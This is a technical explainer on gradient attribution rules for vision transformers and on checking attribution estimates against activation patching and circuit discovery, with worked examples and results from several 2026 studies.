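| RelP | Constant attention weights | Constant gate Φ(a) | Constant divisor | Half to each factor of a multiplicative gate |
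| GIM | Slope of a softmax with temperature 2 | Slope at this image | Constant divisor | Half to each factor |

Treating a value as a constant takes one line of code. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and sets the value's gradient to zero in the backward pass. A softmax with temperature 2 divides the scores by 2 before exponentiating them, which makes the weights more even. GIM uses this softmax only to compute gradients, so the model's predictions do not change.

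ViT-B/16 doesn't have the multiplicative gates in the last column, which occur in feed-forward layers that multiply two parallel branches (SwiGLU). On this model, LibraGrad and RelP with its simplest rule for linear layers use the same backward pass. They differ only in that LibraGrad multiplies the slopes by the activation, while RelP multiplies them by the difference between the activations on two inputs. Evidence about one therefore bears on the other, even though Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad on vision models and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on language models.

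### FullGrad-completeness

Mehri and colleagues start from a property they call FullGrad-completeness. A function f has it if we get exactly its output when we multiply every input $x_k$ and every bias $b_i$ by its slope and add up the results:

$$\sum_k x_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} + \sum_i b_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i} = f(x).$$

A ReLU is complete because its slope times its input equals its output. With an input of 3, the slope is 1 and the output is 3, and with a negative input, the slope and the output are both 0. Sums and chains of complete functions are also complete. Convolutional networks with ReLU consist of such functions, and Mehri and colleagues argue that this is why gradient-based explanations worked well on them.

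A benchmark on 1,000 ImageNet images fits that argument. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) measured how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. For integrated gradients, it did so on 92% of images with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but on 64% with ViT-B/16. For the plain gradient, the rate fell from 82% to 65%. A random pixel falls inside the box on about 61% of images because the objects are large and central, so both methods were barely better than chance on the vision transformer. The two networks differ in many ways, so the benchmark doesn't show that missing completeness caused the whole drop.

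Transformers lose completeness at products. Edin and colleagues give a small example. Suppose an activation X = 3 feeds both a query, 4X = 12, and a key, 5X = 15. Their product is 180. If we set X to zero, the product falls to zero, so the true change is 180. The slope of the product with respect to X is

$$4\cdot 15 + 12\cdot 5 = 120,$$

and 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true change. The term 4 · 15 covers the effect of X through the query with the key fixed, and the term 12 · 5 covers its effect through the key with the query fixed. Each one alone accounts for the full 180, so their sum counts it twice. Mehri and colleagues prove that this happens for any product of two complete functions: the contributions add up to 2f(x).

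Halving the slope corrects the estimate to 180, but the correction is exact only if X goes all the way to zero. If X goes from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, from 180 to 80. The plain gradient gives an estimate of 120, and the halved gradient gives 60, which is further off. Halving also assumes that the activation feeds both factors. If it feeds only the query and the key stays at 15, the plain gradient gives the correct 180 and halving gives 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since the output of a single head or neuron may project much more strongly onto the queries than onto the keys.

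Division has the opposite problem. Layer normalisation turns a token with entries 1 and 3 into −1 and 1, and does the same to a token with entries 2 and 6. Scaling a token does not change the result, so the slope in the direction of the token is zero. Multiplying each entry by its slope and adding up therefore gives zero, however important the token is. In practice the sum is slightly different from zero because the denominator includes a tiny constant. If we treat the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient, the same calculation gives the outputs, −1 and 1.

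Mehri and colleagues measured how much the total of the scores differs from the model's output, using 100 images for each of seven models. The average error was 8.3 for activation times gradient, 6.2 for integrated gradients with 50 steps and a baseline of zero, and 0.0 for LibraGrad with the bias terms included. Integrated gradients should have no error in theory, but Mehri and colleagues prove that numerical instability is unavoidable with a fixed number of steps.

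Completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the change in output when the activation goes from zero to its current value. Patching instead compares two activations that are usually both nonzero. With a constant gate, a GELU input of 1 gets a score of 0.841, which equals GELU(1) − GELU(0), while the plain gradient gives 1.083. For changes that don't start at zero, the constant gate can be far off.

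### A head turns towards one patch

Suppose an attention head attends to two patches whose values are 1 and 0. Both attention scores are initially 0, so both weights are 0.5 and the output is 0.5. If a feature raises the first score to 2, the first weight becomes $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.881$ and the output rises by 0.381.

The slope of the first weight with respect to its own score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The plain gradient therefore estimates a change of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is about 30% too high because the softmax flattens out as the weight grows. With frozen attention, the backward pass treats both weights as constants, so the estimate is 0 even though the feature changed the head's output by moving its attention.

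If we instead lower the score from 2 to 0, the output falls by 0.381. The slope at 2 is 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105, so the plain gradient predicts a change of −0.210, little more than half of the true change. Frozen attention again gives 0.

Frozen attention still counts changes in what a head copies. Suppose the feature raises the first score to 2 and doubles the first value from 1 to 2. The output rises from 0.5 to 0.881 × 2 = 1.762, an increase of 1.262. Frozen attention attributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the change in value. It omits the remaining 0.762, which comes from the higher weight on the doubled value. The plain gradient adds 0.5 for the change in score, for a total of 1.0.

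### A neuron switches on

When a GELU neuron's input goes from −1 to 1, its output goes from −0.159 to 0.841, so the true change is 1.0.

At −1, the slope Φ(a) + a φ(a) is 0.159 − 0.242 = −0.083, so the plain gradient estimate is −0.083 × 2 = −0.167, which has the wrong sign. GELU has a shallow dip below zero and is still falling at −1, so a small increase in the input lowers the output. The gradient is correct for a small step, but the actual step crosses the dip.

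Holding the gate constant at Φ(−1) = 0.159 drops the second term and gives 0.159 × 2 = 0.317. The sign is now right, but more than two thirds of the change is missing. This calculation leaves out the gate's opening from 0.159 to 0.841, which makes the neuron fire.

| Change | True | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Constant weights or gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score from 0 to 2 | 0.381 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0 |
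| Attention score from 2 to 0 | −0.381 | −0.210 | −0.381 | 0 |
| GELU input from −1 to 1 | 1.000 | −0.167 | 1.000 | 0.317 |
| GELU input from 1 to −1 | −1.000 | −2.167 | −1.000 | −1.683 |

With enough points, integrated gradients is exact in all four rows because it follows the change from start to end. This result applies to one operation and a path between the two activations we are comparing. On a path from a black image to a photograph, the change passes through 12 blocks, and the model may not behave normally on the half-dark images in between. This probably helps explain why Marks and colleagues got good estimates in a language model with ten points between two activations, while integrated gradients from the pixels did so poorly on ViT-B/16.

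### Redundant patches

A zebra's flank covers many patches, and several of them may give the class token the same information. Edin and colleagues show that the gradient with respect to an attention score vanishes in this situation, which they call attention self-repair.

Let $A_j$ be the weight that a token gives to patch j, $s_j$ the attention score behind it, and $g_j$ the slope of the class score z with respect to $A_j$. Raising $s_j$ raises $A_j$ by $A_j(1-A_j)$ per unit and lowers every other weight $A_k$ by $A_jA_k$. Since the weights sum to one, $1-A_j$ equals the sum of the other weights, and the two effects combine to

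$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = A_j\sum_{k\neq j}A_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

Each term contains the difference between two slopes. If patches j and k contribute the same thing, $g_j = g_k$ and their term is zero. If patch k contributes something different but has almost no weight, its term is also close to zero. So if all patches with noticeable weight contribute the same thing, the slope is close to zero for each of them, even if the model depends heavily on them as a group.

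Suppose a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on patches with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. The slope of the output with respect to the first score is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. If we remove either of the first two scores, the softmax moves its weight to the other patch and the output stays at 1. If we remove both, the weight moves to the third patch and the output drops to 0. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad with two soldiers. Stopping either one doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time makes it look as if neither is responsible.

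Real softmax weights are never exactly zero. With scores of 4, 4 and 0, the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the output is 0.991. Setting the first score to 0 lowers the output by 0.009. Setting both high scores to 0 lowers it by 0.324, about 19 times the sum of the two separate effects. The plain gradient estimates a drop of 0.036 for the joint change.

GIM computes the slope from a flatter softmax. At temperature 2 the weights are 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, so the third patch has enough weight to affect the estimate. With these weights, the formula above gives an estimate of 0.237 for the joint change, much closer to 0.324. GIM also halves products, which would reduce the estimate again. The estimate improves because the flatter softmax overstates how easily attention could move elsewhere, which happens to resemble the effect of a large joint change.

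Whether the joint effect is appropriate depends on the feature. A "stripes" feature on one patch changes that patch's key, so it changes only one of the class token's scores. If the neighbouring patch can compensate, the feature's effect may be zero. A feature on the class token changes its query and therefore all its scores at once, so the joint effect is relevant. GIM always assumes that the interacting scores change together, which Edin and colleagues describe as a naive assumption that can fail for some inputs and perturbations.

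They found self-repair in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. They tested only language models. Self-repair may well be at least as common in vision transformers, because neighbouring image patches often resemble each other more than neighbouring words do. Integrated gradients does not solve the problem if we change one score at a time, because it accurately measures the effect of that change, which is close to zero.

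### How much the corrections help

Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad by deleting image patches in order of attribution score, highest first, and measuring how quickly the model's prediction broke down. A higher number means a faster breakdown, and therefore a better ranking of patches. They tested ViT-B on 1,000 images from each of four datasets: ImageNet, a harder variant of ImageNet, medical X-rays and pet photographs. Deleting patches in random order scored 26.9 on average.

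FullGrad+ sums activation times gradient over every layer and adds every bias times its gradient. It scored 48.1 with plain gradients and 62.8 with LibraGrad, while integrated gradients scored 36.6. Activation times gradient at the input improved only from 37.0 to 38.1 with LibraGrad, and on the X-rays it worsened from 25.5 to 21.6. Much of the 62.8 therefore depends on summing over layers as well as on better gradients.

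They also removed the corrections one at a time on another vision transformer, EVA2-S, which uses SwiGLU.

| Corrections in the backward pass of EVA2-S | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.0 |
| All | 71.7 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except LayerNorm | 49.9 |
| All except attention and LayerNorm | 61.2 |
| All except the activation function | 71.6 |
| All except the SwiGLU product | 67.0 |

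Treating the LayerNorm divisor as a constant matters most, and almost the entire gain disappears without it. Correcting the activation function hardly matters, which Mehri and colleagues attribute to these functions often operating in saturated regimes, where the gate is close to 0 or 1 and hardly changes. The corrections also interact, since freezing attention worsens the ranking from 61.2 to 49.9 when LayerNorm is uncorrected but improves it from 65.2 to 71.7 when LayerNorm is corrected.

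The third row is the useful one for understanding modules. Without frozen attention, the backward pass keeps 17.2 of the 23.7 points that the full set of corrections gains. Freezing attention adds the other 6.5 points in this test, but it removes all the credit that would have reached queries and keys. The proportions may differ on ViT-B/16, which has no SwiGLU.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP directly with activation patching, so their test is closer to the purpose of scoring modules. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which a language model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, plain attribution patching had almost no correlation with activation patching (0.006), while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. The 0.006 does not mean that every estimate was bad, because they used the Pearson correlation, which a few extreme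 estimates in one layer can ruin. RelP also did better on the other seven language models they tried.

The comparison changes all the rules at once, so it does not show which one fixed the feed-forward scores. The LayerNorm rule is a good candidate, since Nanda had already blamed LayerNorm for errors in the residual stream. Gains were smaller for attention-layer outputs, possibly because RelP freezes attention and therefore omits an early head's influence on where later heads attend.

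In Pythia-70M, a small language model, RelP also found sparse feature circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using one backward pass instead of ten.

The evidence for GIM also comes from language models. On a circuit-discovery benchmark with four models, GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the better variant of integrated gradients, 0.93 for plain gradients and 0.27 for random circuits. The score is higher for circuits that preserve the model's performance, and it accounts for the sign of each attribution. On the benchmark's other measure, which ignores signs, GIM and integrated gradients were about equal.

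GIM's new rule, the flatter softmax, contributes less than its other corrections. Edin and colleagues removed the highest-scoring words from questions in the BoolQ dataset and measured how much Gemma-2 2B's prediction worsened. The full method scored 0.59, compared with 0.09 without halving, 0.37 without the constant divisor, and 0.53 without the flatter softmax. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, removing the flatter softmax raised the score on five of six datasets. The self-repair argument is mathematically sound, but the practical benefit of the flatter softmax varies between models.

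These averages do not give the error for any particular module. For example, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that attribution patching underestimates the effect of one GPT-2 head by a factor of 4.4.

### What a frozen rule removes

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write every layer of a vision transformer as an input-dependent linear map applied to its own input, F(X) = L(X)X + B. For attention, L(X) contains the attention weights. For GELU, it contains the gates. The slope of the layer then has two parts:

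$$D_XF = \underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effective transformation}} + \underbrace{\big(D_XL(X)(\cdot)\big)X}_{\text{operator variation}}.$$

The effective transformation is what the layer does to its input on this image, and the operator variation is how that transformation would change if the input changed. Freezing the weights, gates and divisors keeps the effective transformation and removes the operator variation.

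DAVE is meant to produce stable heatmaps that show which pixels support a prediction, so Wróbel and colleagues drop the operator variation, which can amplify small, irregular fluctuations in the input. The deletion makes sense for that purpose, but it removes the terms needed to explain why a head attends to the zebra's neck or what makes a neuron fire. In an attention layer, the operator variation is the part of the gradient that involves queries and keys, and in a GELU it is the term a φ(a), which covers the opening and closing of the gate.

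The rules also affect which features enter a circuit. A "four-legged animal" feature on the class token might cause a head to attend to stripes. If the feature affects the class score only through that attention, freezing attention leaves it out of the circuit, even though the head would not have attended to the stripes without it.

A middle option is to give credit to the attention weights without tracing what produced them. TransMM, a method for vision transformers, multiplies each weight by the slope of the class score with respect to that weight. In the example with three patches, each of the two redundant patches gets 0.5, while the slopes of their scores are zero. This shows which connections mattered but not which features produced them. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) rescales TransMM's attention maps with scores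 from sparse autoencoder features. On three datasets, this improved a deletion test by 1.8% to 10.8% and SaCo, another faithfulness measure, by 10.5% to 34.8%.

### Frozen and live attention in vision transformers

Several studies from 2026 compare frozen attention in vision transformers with rules that let the backward pass go through the softmax. The best-known live rule is AttnLRP, which splits the credit for a head's output equally between weights and values and then passes the weights' half on to the attention scores. For a score $s_j$ it uses

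$$R_{s_j} = s_j\sum_k\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial s_j}\,\frac{R_{A_k}}{A_k},$$

where R stands for the credit, or relevance, of a quantity.

Applying the formula to our first example shows how credit is lost. The scores are 2 and 0, and the head outputs 0.881. The first value and the first weight each get half of this, 0.440. Passing the weight's half through the softmax gives 2 × 0.105 × 0.5 = 0.105 to the first score and 0 to the second. The remaining 0.335 isn't assigned to either score, because the head would give the first patch a weight of 0.5 even if both scores were 0. About 62% of the credit is left after this one head, and the loss can repeat in each of a vision transformer's 12 layers.

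*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by testing individual rules on 200 images. Frozen attention retained 0.82 of the total credit, while the rule that goes through the softmax retained 0.29. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) reports a similar result for DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. Treating queries and keys as constants conserved credit substantially better than the full set of AttnLRP rules.

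However, conserving credit does not guarantee that an attribution points at the right object. In the HiLRP experiments on ViT-B, the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 70% of images with frozen attention and 78% with AttnLRP. On DeiT-B, a vision transformer of similar size with a different training procedure, frozen attention scored higher, at 90% against 84%. A random pixel falls on the object in about 61% of images. Each model was tested on 100 images, so the two methods differ by only six to eight images, which is too few to show which one locates objects better.

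*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes backward passes as games in which two players route credit through the network. On ViT-B/16, its localisation score was 0.711 when credit flowed only through the values and 0.624 when the full gradient passed through the attention block. The researchers made this comparison with the settings that gave the best localisation, which may favour the values-only version. They note that their explanation holds for the network "conditioned on its realized attention pattern", that is, it takes the attention weights for the given image as fixed.

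These results support frozen attention for heatmaps on vision transformers, though the advantage depends on the model and the measure. The tests all score pixels or patches after credit has passed through the entire network. A rule could do well on them and still give a poor estimate for a particular head, because errors in different modules can cancel and because an object's location is weak evidence of how the model recognises it.

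Faithfulness Correlation, a popular measure of faithfulness, does not help much either. It measures how closely the scores of random sets of pixels match the drop in output when those pixels are masked. In the HiLRP experiments, its average over images lay between −0.072 and 0.085 for all 118 combinations of model and method, while individual images varied with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Methods that located the object well scored no better than the others. Šula reports gains of 9.7% to 43.0% on the same measure, but a large relative gain on a number close to zero may not mean much.

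### Which rule to use

Treating LayerNorm's divisor as a constant is the safest correction. It produced most of LibraGrad's gain on EVA2-S and improved GIM in most tests on language models, and it leaves the attention weights and the neurons' gates free to change. However, the gradient then misses how a large output from one module shrinks the relative size of everything else in the token.

Whether to freeze attention depends on the question. Freezing usually helps when ranking features or patches by their importance for a given image. When explaining an attention head, it leaves out how the head computes its attention weights, which is half of what there is to explain. A zero gradient through frozen attention weights also doesn't show that a feature has no influence on attention, because freezing makes that gradient zero for every feature.

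Running the backward pass twice, with the same rules everywhere except at the softmax, takes little compute. The difference between the two scores estimates the credit that passes through queries and keys. In the example with two patches, the scores are 0.5 and 0, which shows that the feature acts by moving attention. A difference close to zero is harder to interpret, because the feature may have no influence on attention or redundant patches may be hiding its influence. The flatter softmax of GIM can help tell these cases apart. The same comparison works for the GELU, with the gate held constant in one of the two passes. For neurons far below zero, however, both scores are close to zero because the slope and the gate are too. Integrated gradients between two photographs is the better choice if one of them turns the neuron on.

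Whichever rule one picks, it is worth checking that the code applies it. Nishankar and colleagues found that the timm library, from which many researchers load vision transformers, defines some normalisation layers so that patching their parent class does not change them. If one such layer keeps its ordinary slope, the credit for each token sums to exactly zero at that point, without raising an error. The heatmap can still look convincing, because scores that sum to zero still have a highest point. Comparing the total credit at each layer with the class score exposes the mistake.

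## Checking gradient scores by intervening on heads and feed-forward layers

A gradient score estimates how much the class score would change if a module's output changed. Activation patching makes the change and measures the result, which tests the size and sign of the estimate. This takes little compute for whole modules in a vision transformer. ViT-B/16 has 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers, so patching each one once, at all 197 tokens together, takes 156 forward passes per pair of images. Gradient estimates become necessary for smaller units, such as a head at a single token, a neuron, or the connection between two modules.

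### Comparing like with like

The score and the patch must refer to the same unit. A head's score may cover its output at one token, its output at all tokens, or only its queries. A score may also describe an edge, the part of a later module's input that comes from one earlier module. For neurons, one can patch the value before or after the GELU. Both patches have the same effect, but Kramár and colleagues base their estimates on the value after the GELU because the rest of the network responds to it more linearly.

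Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between the original activation and a replacement, so a patch that checks the score also has to insert that replacement. Kim and colleagues measure each feature against its median over the dataset. If the check used an inpainted photograph instead, a disagreement could come from the gradient or from the different replacement. The gradient has to come from the run being patched. A gradient from the zebra photograph estimates the effect of inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run. Estimating how much a clean activation restores in the corrupted run requires the gradient from the corrupted run.

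The output measure also needs a nonzero gradient in the unpatched model. Some circuit studies use the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of the unpatched model. In the unpatched model it is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient is also zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) avoid it for this reason in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. The logit of the target class doesn't have this problem.

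Plotting each unit's gradient score against its measured effect shows whether the scores are too large or too small overall. Counting how many of the ten units with the largest measured effects are also in the gradient's top ten shows how well the scores identify the most important units. When there are too many units to patch, people usually patch only those with the highest scores. This exposes scores that are too high, but it cannot find important units whose scores are too low. Kramár and colleagues look for these by patching random subsets of the remaining units together. If effects roughly add up, subsets that contain an important unit change the output more than subsets without it, and a statistical test on the difference gives an upper bound on any effect the gradient could have missed.

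### Corrupted images

Swapping one name in a sentence gives another sentence that could have occurred in the training data, but photographs have no equivalent edit. The evidence for "zebra" covers dozens of patches, there is no list of alternatives for any of them, and a crude edit such as a grey box adds a new object to the image.

Żukowska and colleagues inpaint the object and keep the background, using ImageNet pictures from the ForAug dataset. A connection that carries only background information then has nearly the same value in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect. This focuses the test on the object but hides any use the model makes of the background. If we inpaint a hummingbird and leave its feeder in place, patching a head that responds to the feeder will have little effect, even if the model relies on feeders to recognise hummingbirds.

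Smaller edits to an image can be used to test narrower hypotheses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies a vision transformer that counts objects, and corrupts an image of two objects by removing one. *V-SEAM* (2025) describes editing an attribute, object or relation in one region of an image, then restoring clean values only at that region's tokens. Patching only those tokens misses part of the edit's effect, because attention spreads the edit to other tokens from the first block onwards.

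Replacing an activation with its mean or median over a dataset needs no second image, so it works for any photograph. But the mean output of a head may be a vector that no image produces, and replacing many units at once may give later modules a combination of inputs that never occurs in practice. The replacement also removes everything specific to the image from the activation, including information about the background.

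Noise is the least selective option. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds Gaussian noise of three standard deviations to all visual tokens, enough to reduce accuracy to chance, and then restores one component at a time. This needs no segmentation model, but noise destroys colour, texture and shape together, so a successful restoration shows only that some visual information passes through the component.

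Inpainting is probably the best default for studying how a model recognises a class. The test is worth repeating with median replacement, because a head that ranks high under both methods is less likely to owe its rank to flaws in either one.

### How far off the estimates are

Syed and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to edges and keeps the k edges with the highest absolute scores as the circuit. On a small language model that completes the documentation of Python functions, the scores had an R² of only 0.27 against the effects of actually patching the edges. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they take to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects.

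Even so, EAP did well at recovering circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. On two of three tasks it beat ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which removes edges one at a time and uses a real patch to check whether each removal matters. EAP's scores can rank edges usefully even if their sizes are wrong. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend this order.

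Kramár and colleagues (2024) found that attribution patching can miss important units when the softmax saturates or when a module's direct effect on the output cancels with its effect through later modules. Suppose a head raises the zebra logit by 3.0 directly and lowers it by 2.9 through later modules, so its real effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by only 3%, the estimate is 0.013, about eight times too small.

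Their improved method, AtP*, addresses both problems. It recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only from the weights onwards. It also repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time with that layer's gradient set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Setting a layer's gradient to zero breaks any cancellation that runs through that layer. On ViT-B/16 this would take 12 backward passes. In the largest language model they tested, recomputing the weights produced most of the improvement for attention, while the repeated passes corrected the rankings of some of the neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. The repeated passes helped less with averages over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the input.

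They also warn that gradients may approximate the effect of whole layers poorly, and suggest ordinary patching there.

### Errors from the rest of the network

*When Attribution Patching Lies*, from June 2026, gives a more general account of the error. Let M be the output measure, a the unit's activation on the clean input, and δ the change that the patch makes. The patch measures M(a + δ) − M(a), and attribution patching estimates it as the gradient times δ. By Taylor's theorem, the difference between the two is

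$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{L_3}{6}\,\|\delta\|^3.$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to a. It describes how the slopes change as the activation moves. $L_3$ is an upper bound on how fast H changes between the two activations. In the zebra example, the real effect (−3) minus the estimate (−2.6) is −0.4. The first term might account for −0.35 of this and the remainder for −0.05.

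Doubling δ quadruples the first term, so the gradient's accuracy depends on the choice of corruption. For attention heads in the language model Gemma-2-2B, replacing one word in the prompt with a random word gave a median error of 7.4%, using activations from a different prompt gave 16.1%, and setting activations to zero gave 18.3%.

The paper's main finding is that the curvature in H comes mostly from the layers after the patched unit, rather than from the unit's own nonlinearity, such as a neuron's GELU. The unit's output passes through every later layer, and each can add curvature. Across three families of language models, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction. An attention head adds its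 output to the residual stream, and addition has no curvature, so for heads the whole error comes from later modules.

This also complicates the choice of gradient rule. The paper counts GIM, the method with the flatter softmax, among the local fixes, although its rules apply at every layer of the backward pass. For the five heads with the largest real effects, GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. GIM was more accurate in another test, where its median error over all heads of a small model was 2.6%, against 4.4% for plain attribution patching. The choice therefore depends on whether one scores typical heads or the most important ones. GIM was designed for a third goal, finding faithful circuits.

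The size of the error varies greatly between kinds of unit, as these median errors show.

| Unit | Language model | Attribution patching | With second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | GPT-2 Small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention head | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Neuron, after the activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron, before the activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
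| Residual stream | GPT-2 Small | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| Whole feed-forward layer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |

The estimates for whole feed-forward layers are the worst in the table, although the figure comes from one model. A vision transformer has only 12 of these layers, so there is little reason to estimate their effects instead of measuring them directly. The low median errors for attention heads are weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because most heads hardly affect the output. For the five heads that mattered most, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of real effects, depending on the model and task.

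### Screen, flag and fix

The first error term can be calculated without patching. One backward pass gives the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by δ gives a single number, and differentiating that number again gives Hδ. Multiplying by δ once more and halving the result gives the correction. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compares its size with the estimate $\hat\Delta$ to obtain a reliability score:

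$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

For the zebra head, the score is 0.35/2.6 = 0.13, so the estimate is probably good enough. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

The plain gradient does worse when a patch switches on a neuron in a later block by moving its input from −1 to 1. It gives an estimate of −0.167, while the true effect is 1.0. The correction is 0.484, so the reliability score is 2.9. Adding the correction gives 0.317, which has the right sign but is only about a third of the true effect, because the curvature changes too much over such a long step. Splitting the step at 0 and correcting each half gives 0.937. In general, splitting the step into K parts divides the bound on the remaining error by K².

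The workflow is to estimate every unit's effect, flag units with a reliability score above a threshold, and correct only those. On one GPT-2 task, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% to 19% of units in three models but reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%, so the lower threshold seems better unless compute is very limited.

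The score flags most bad estimates, but it also flags many acceptable ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The score was much more accurate after excluding the quarter of units with the smallest activation changes or the smallest effects.

The correction does not always fix the errors that the reliability score flags. The GPT-2 head whose effect attribution patching underestimated by a factor of 4.4 had a reliability score of 1.32. The correction raised its estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, but the real effect was 0.765. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the one-step correction raised the average error for the top five heads from 22% to 47%, while five smaller steps reduced it to 18%.

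Correcting a single head takes two backward passes, more than the one forward pass that patches it exactly. The method saves compute only if one calculation corrects many units, and the paper describes obtaining the corrections for all heads from a single product. If all heads shift together, the entry for head i is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top}\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j,$$

which includes its interactions with every other head. Patching head i alone involves only the term with j = i. Anyone adapting the method should check which of these the code computes. For the 144 heads of ViT-B/16, exact patching avoids the problem. The correction is more useful for the model's 36,864 neurons, each of which has a separate activation at every token.

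### A few exact measurements

Two of the same researchers have since proposed a correction that needs no second derivatives. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observe that many neurons' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They patch a small sample of neurons spread evenly over the range of estimates and add the sample's median error to the estimate of every neuron they do not patch. They use the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. If the sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.30, every remaining estimate rises by 0.02, and the outlier does not affect the correction.

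A test of this method on Gemma-2-9B used 256 patches for each layer of 14,336 neurons. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same compute time was used only to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. Using the median error of the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine settings.

Errors also recur across prompts. On factual questions, correcting each attention head by its average error on earlier prompts reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%. But on a name-completion task, the same correction increased one model's error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large.

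They tested only language models. It would be natural to try the correction on a vision transformer, since people often study a hundred photographs of one class. But objects change size and position between photographs, so a neuron's error at a given patch may recur less than a head's error does in sentences that share a template.

### Vi-CD: patching every connection

Żukowska and colleagues patched the connections of vision transformers directly with Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), an adaptation of ACDC to images that appeared in April 2026. The nodes of its graph are the attention heads, the feed-forward layers, the input and the logits. All heads in a block share one input node. For a model with 12 blocks of 12 heads, this gives 2,041 possible edges, compared with 11,611 if every head had its own input. With shared inputs, however, an edge from a head in block 3 to the attention layer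 in block 9 does not show which of the 12 heads in block 9 uses the information, or whether it affects their queries, keys or values.

Each module v receives the sum of the outputs r of earlier modules u, taken from the photograph x for edges in the circuit and from its inpainted version $\tilde x$ for all others:

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big).$$

Here $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The search begins with every edge in the circuit. It switches one edge to the inpainted version and checks the logit of the target class. If the logit changes by less than a threshold, the search drops the edge permanently and continues with the smaller graph. Żukowska and colleagues ran the search on 128 correctly classified photographs per class and set the thresholds so that circuits kept more than 80% of the original performance.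 They then measured how often the model still chose the right class when only the circuit's edges carried information from the photograph.

Vi-CD was compared with random pruning, EAP and EAP-IG on the same graph. EAP-IG averages the gradients at several points as all activations move together from their clean to their corrupted values. On a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels, Vi-CD reached nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges (about 200). EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, and using ten steps instead of three made little difference. EAP stayed close to random pruning at every circuit size. The pattern was the same on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

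Vi-CD must patch each edge at least once, so finding one circuit takes about 2,000 forward passes over all 128 pairs of images. EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass over the same images. Żukowska and colleagues consider the computation Vi-CD requires the main practical limitation and leave the largest models to future work.

### Different circuits for the same class

The search was repeated 20 times for each class, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. Two circuits for the same class had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, meaning that 60% to 80% of the edges found in at least one of them were in both. If both circuits have 200 edges and a similarity of 0.7, they share about 165 edges. Across classes, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

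Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the model. If either of two heads can supply the stripe information, the search can drop one without harm, and the other then becomes essential. Which one it keeps may depend on small differences between the samples. In that case, a head's absence from a circuit doesn't show that the model never uses it.

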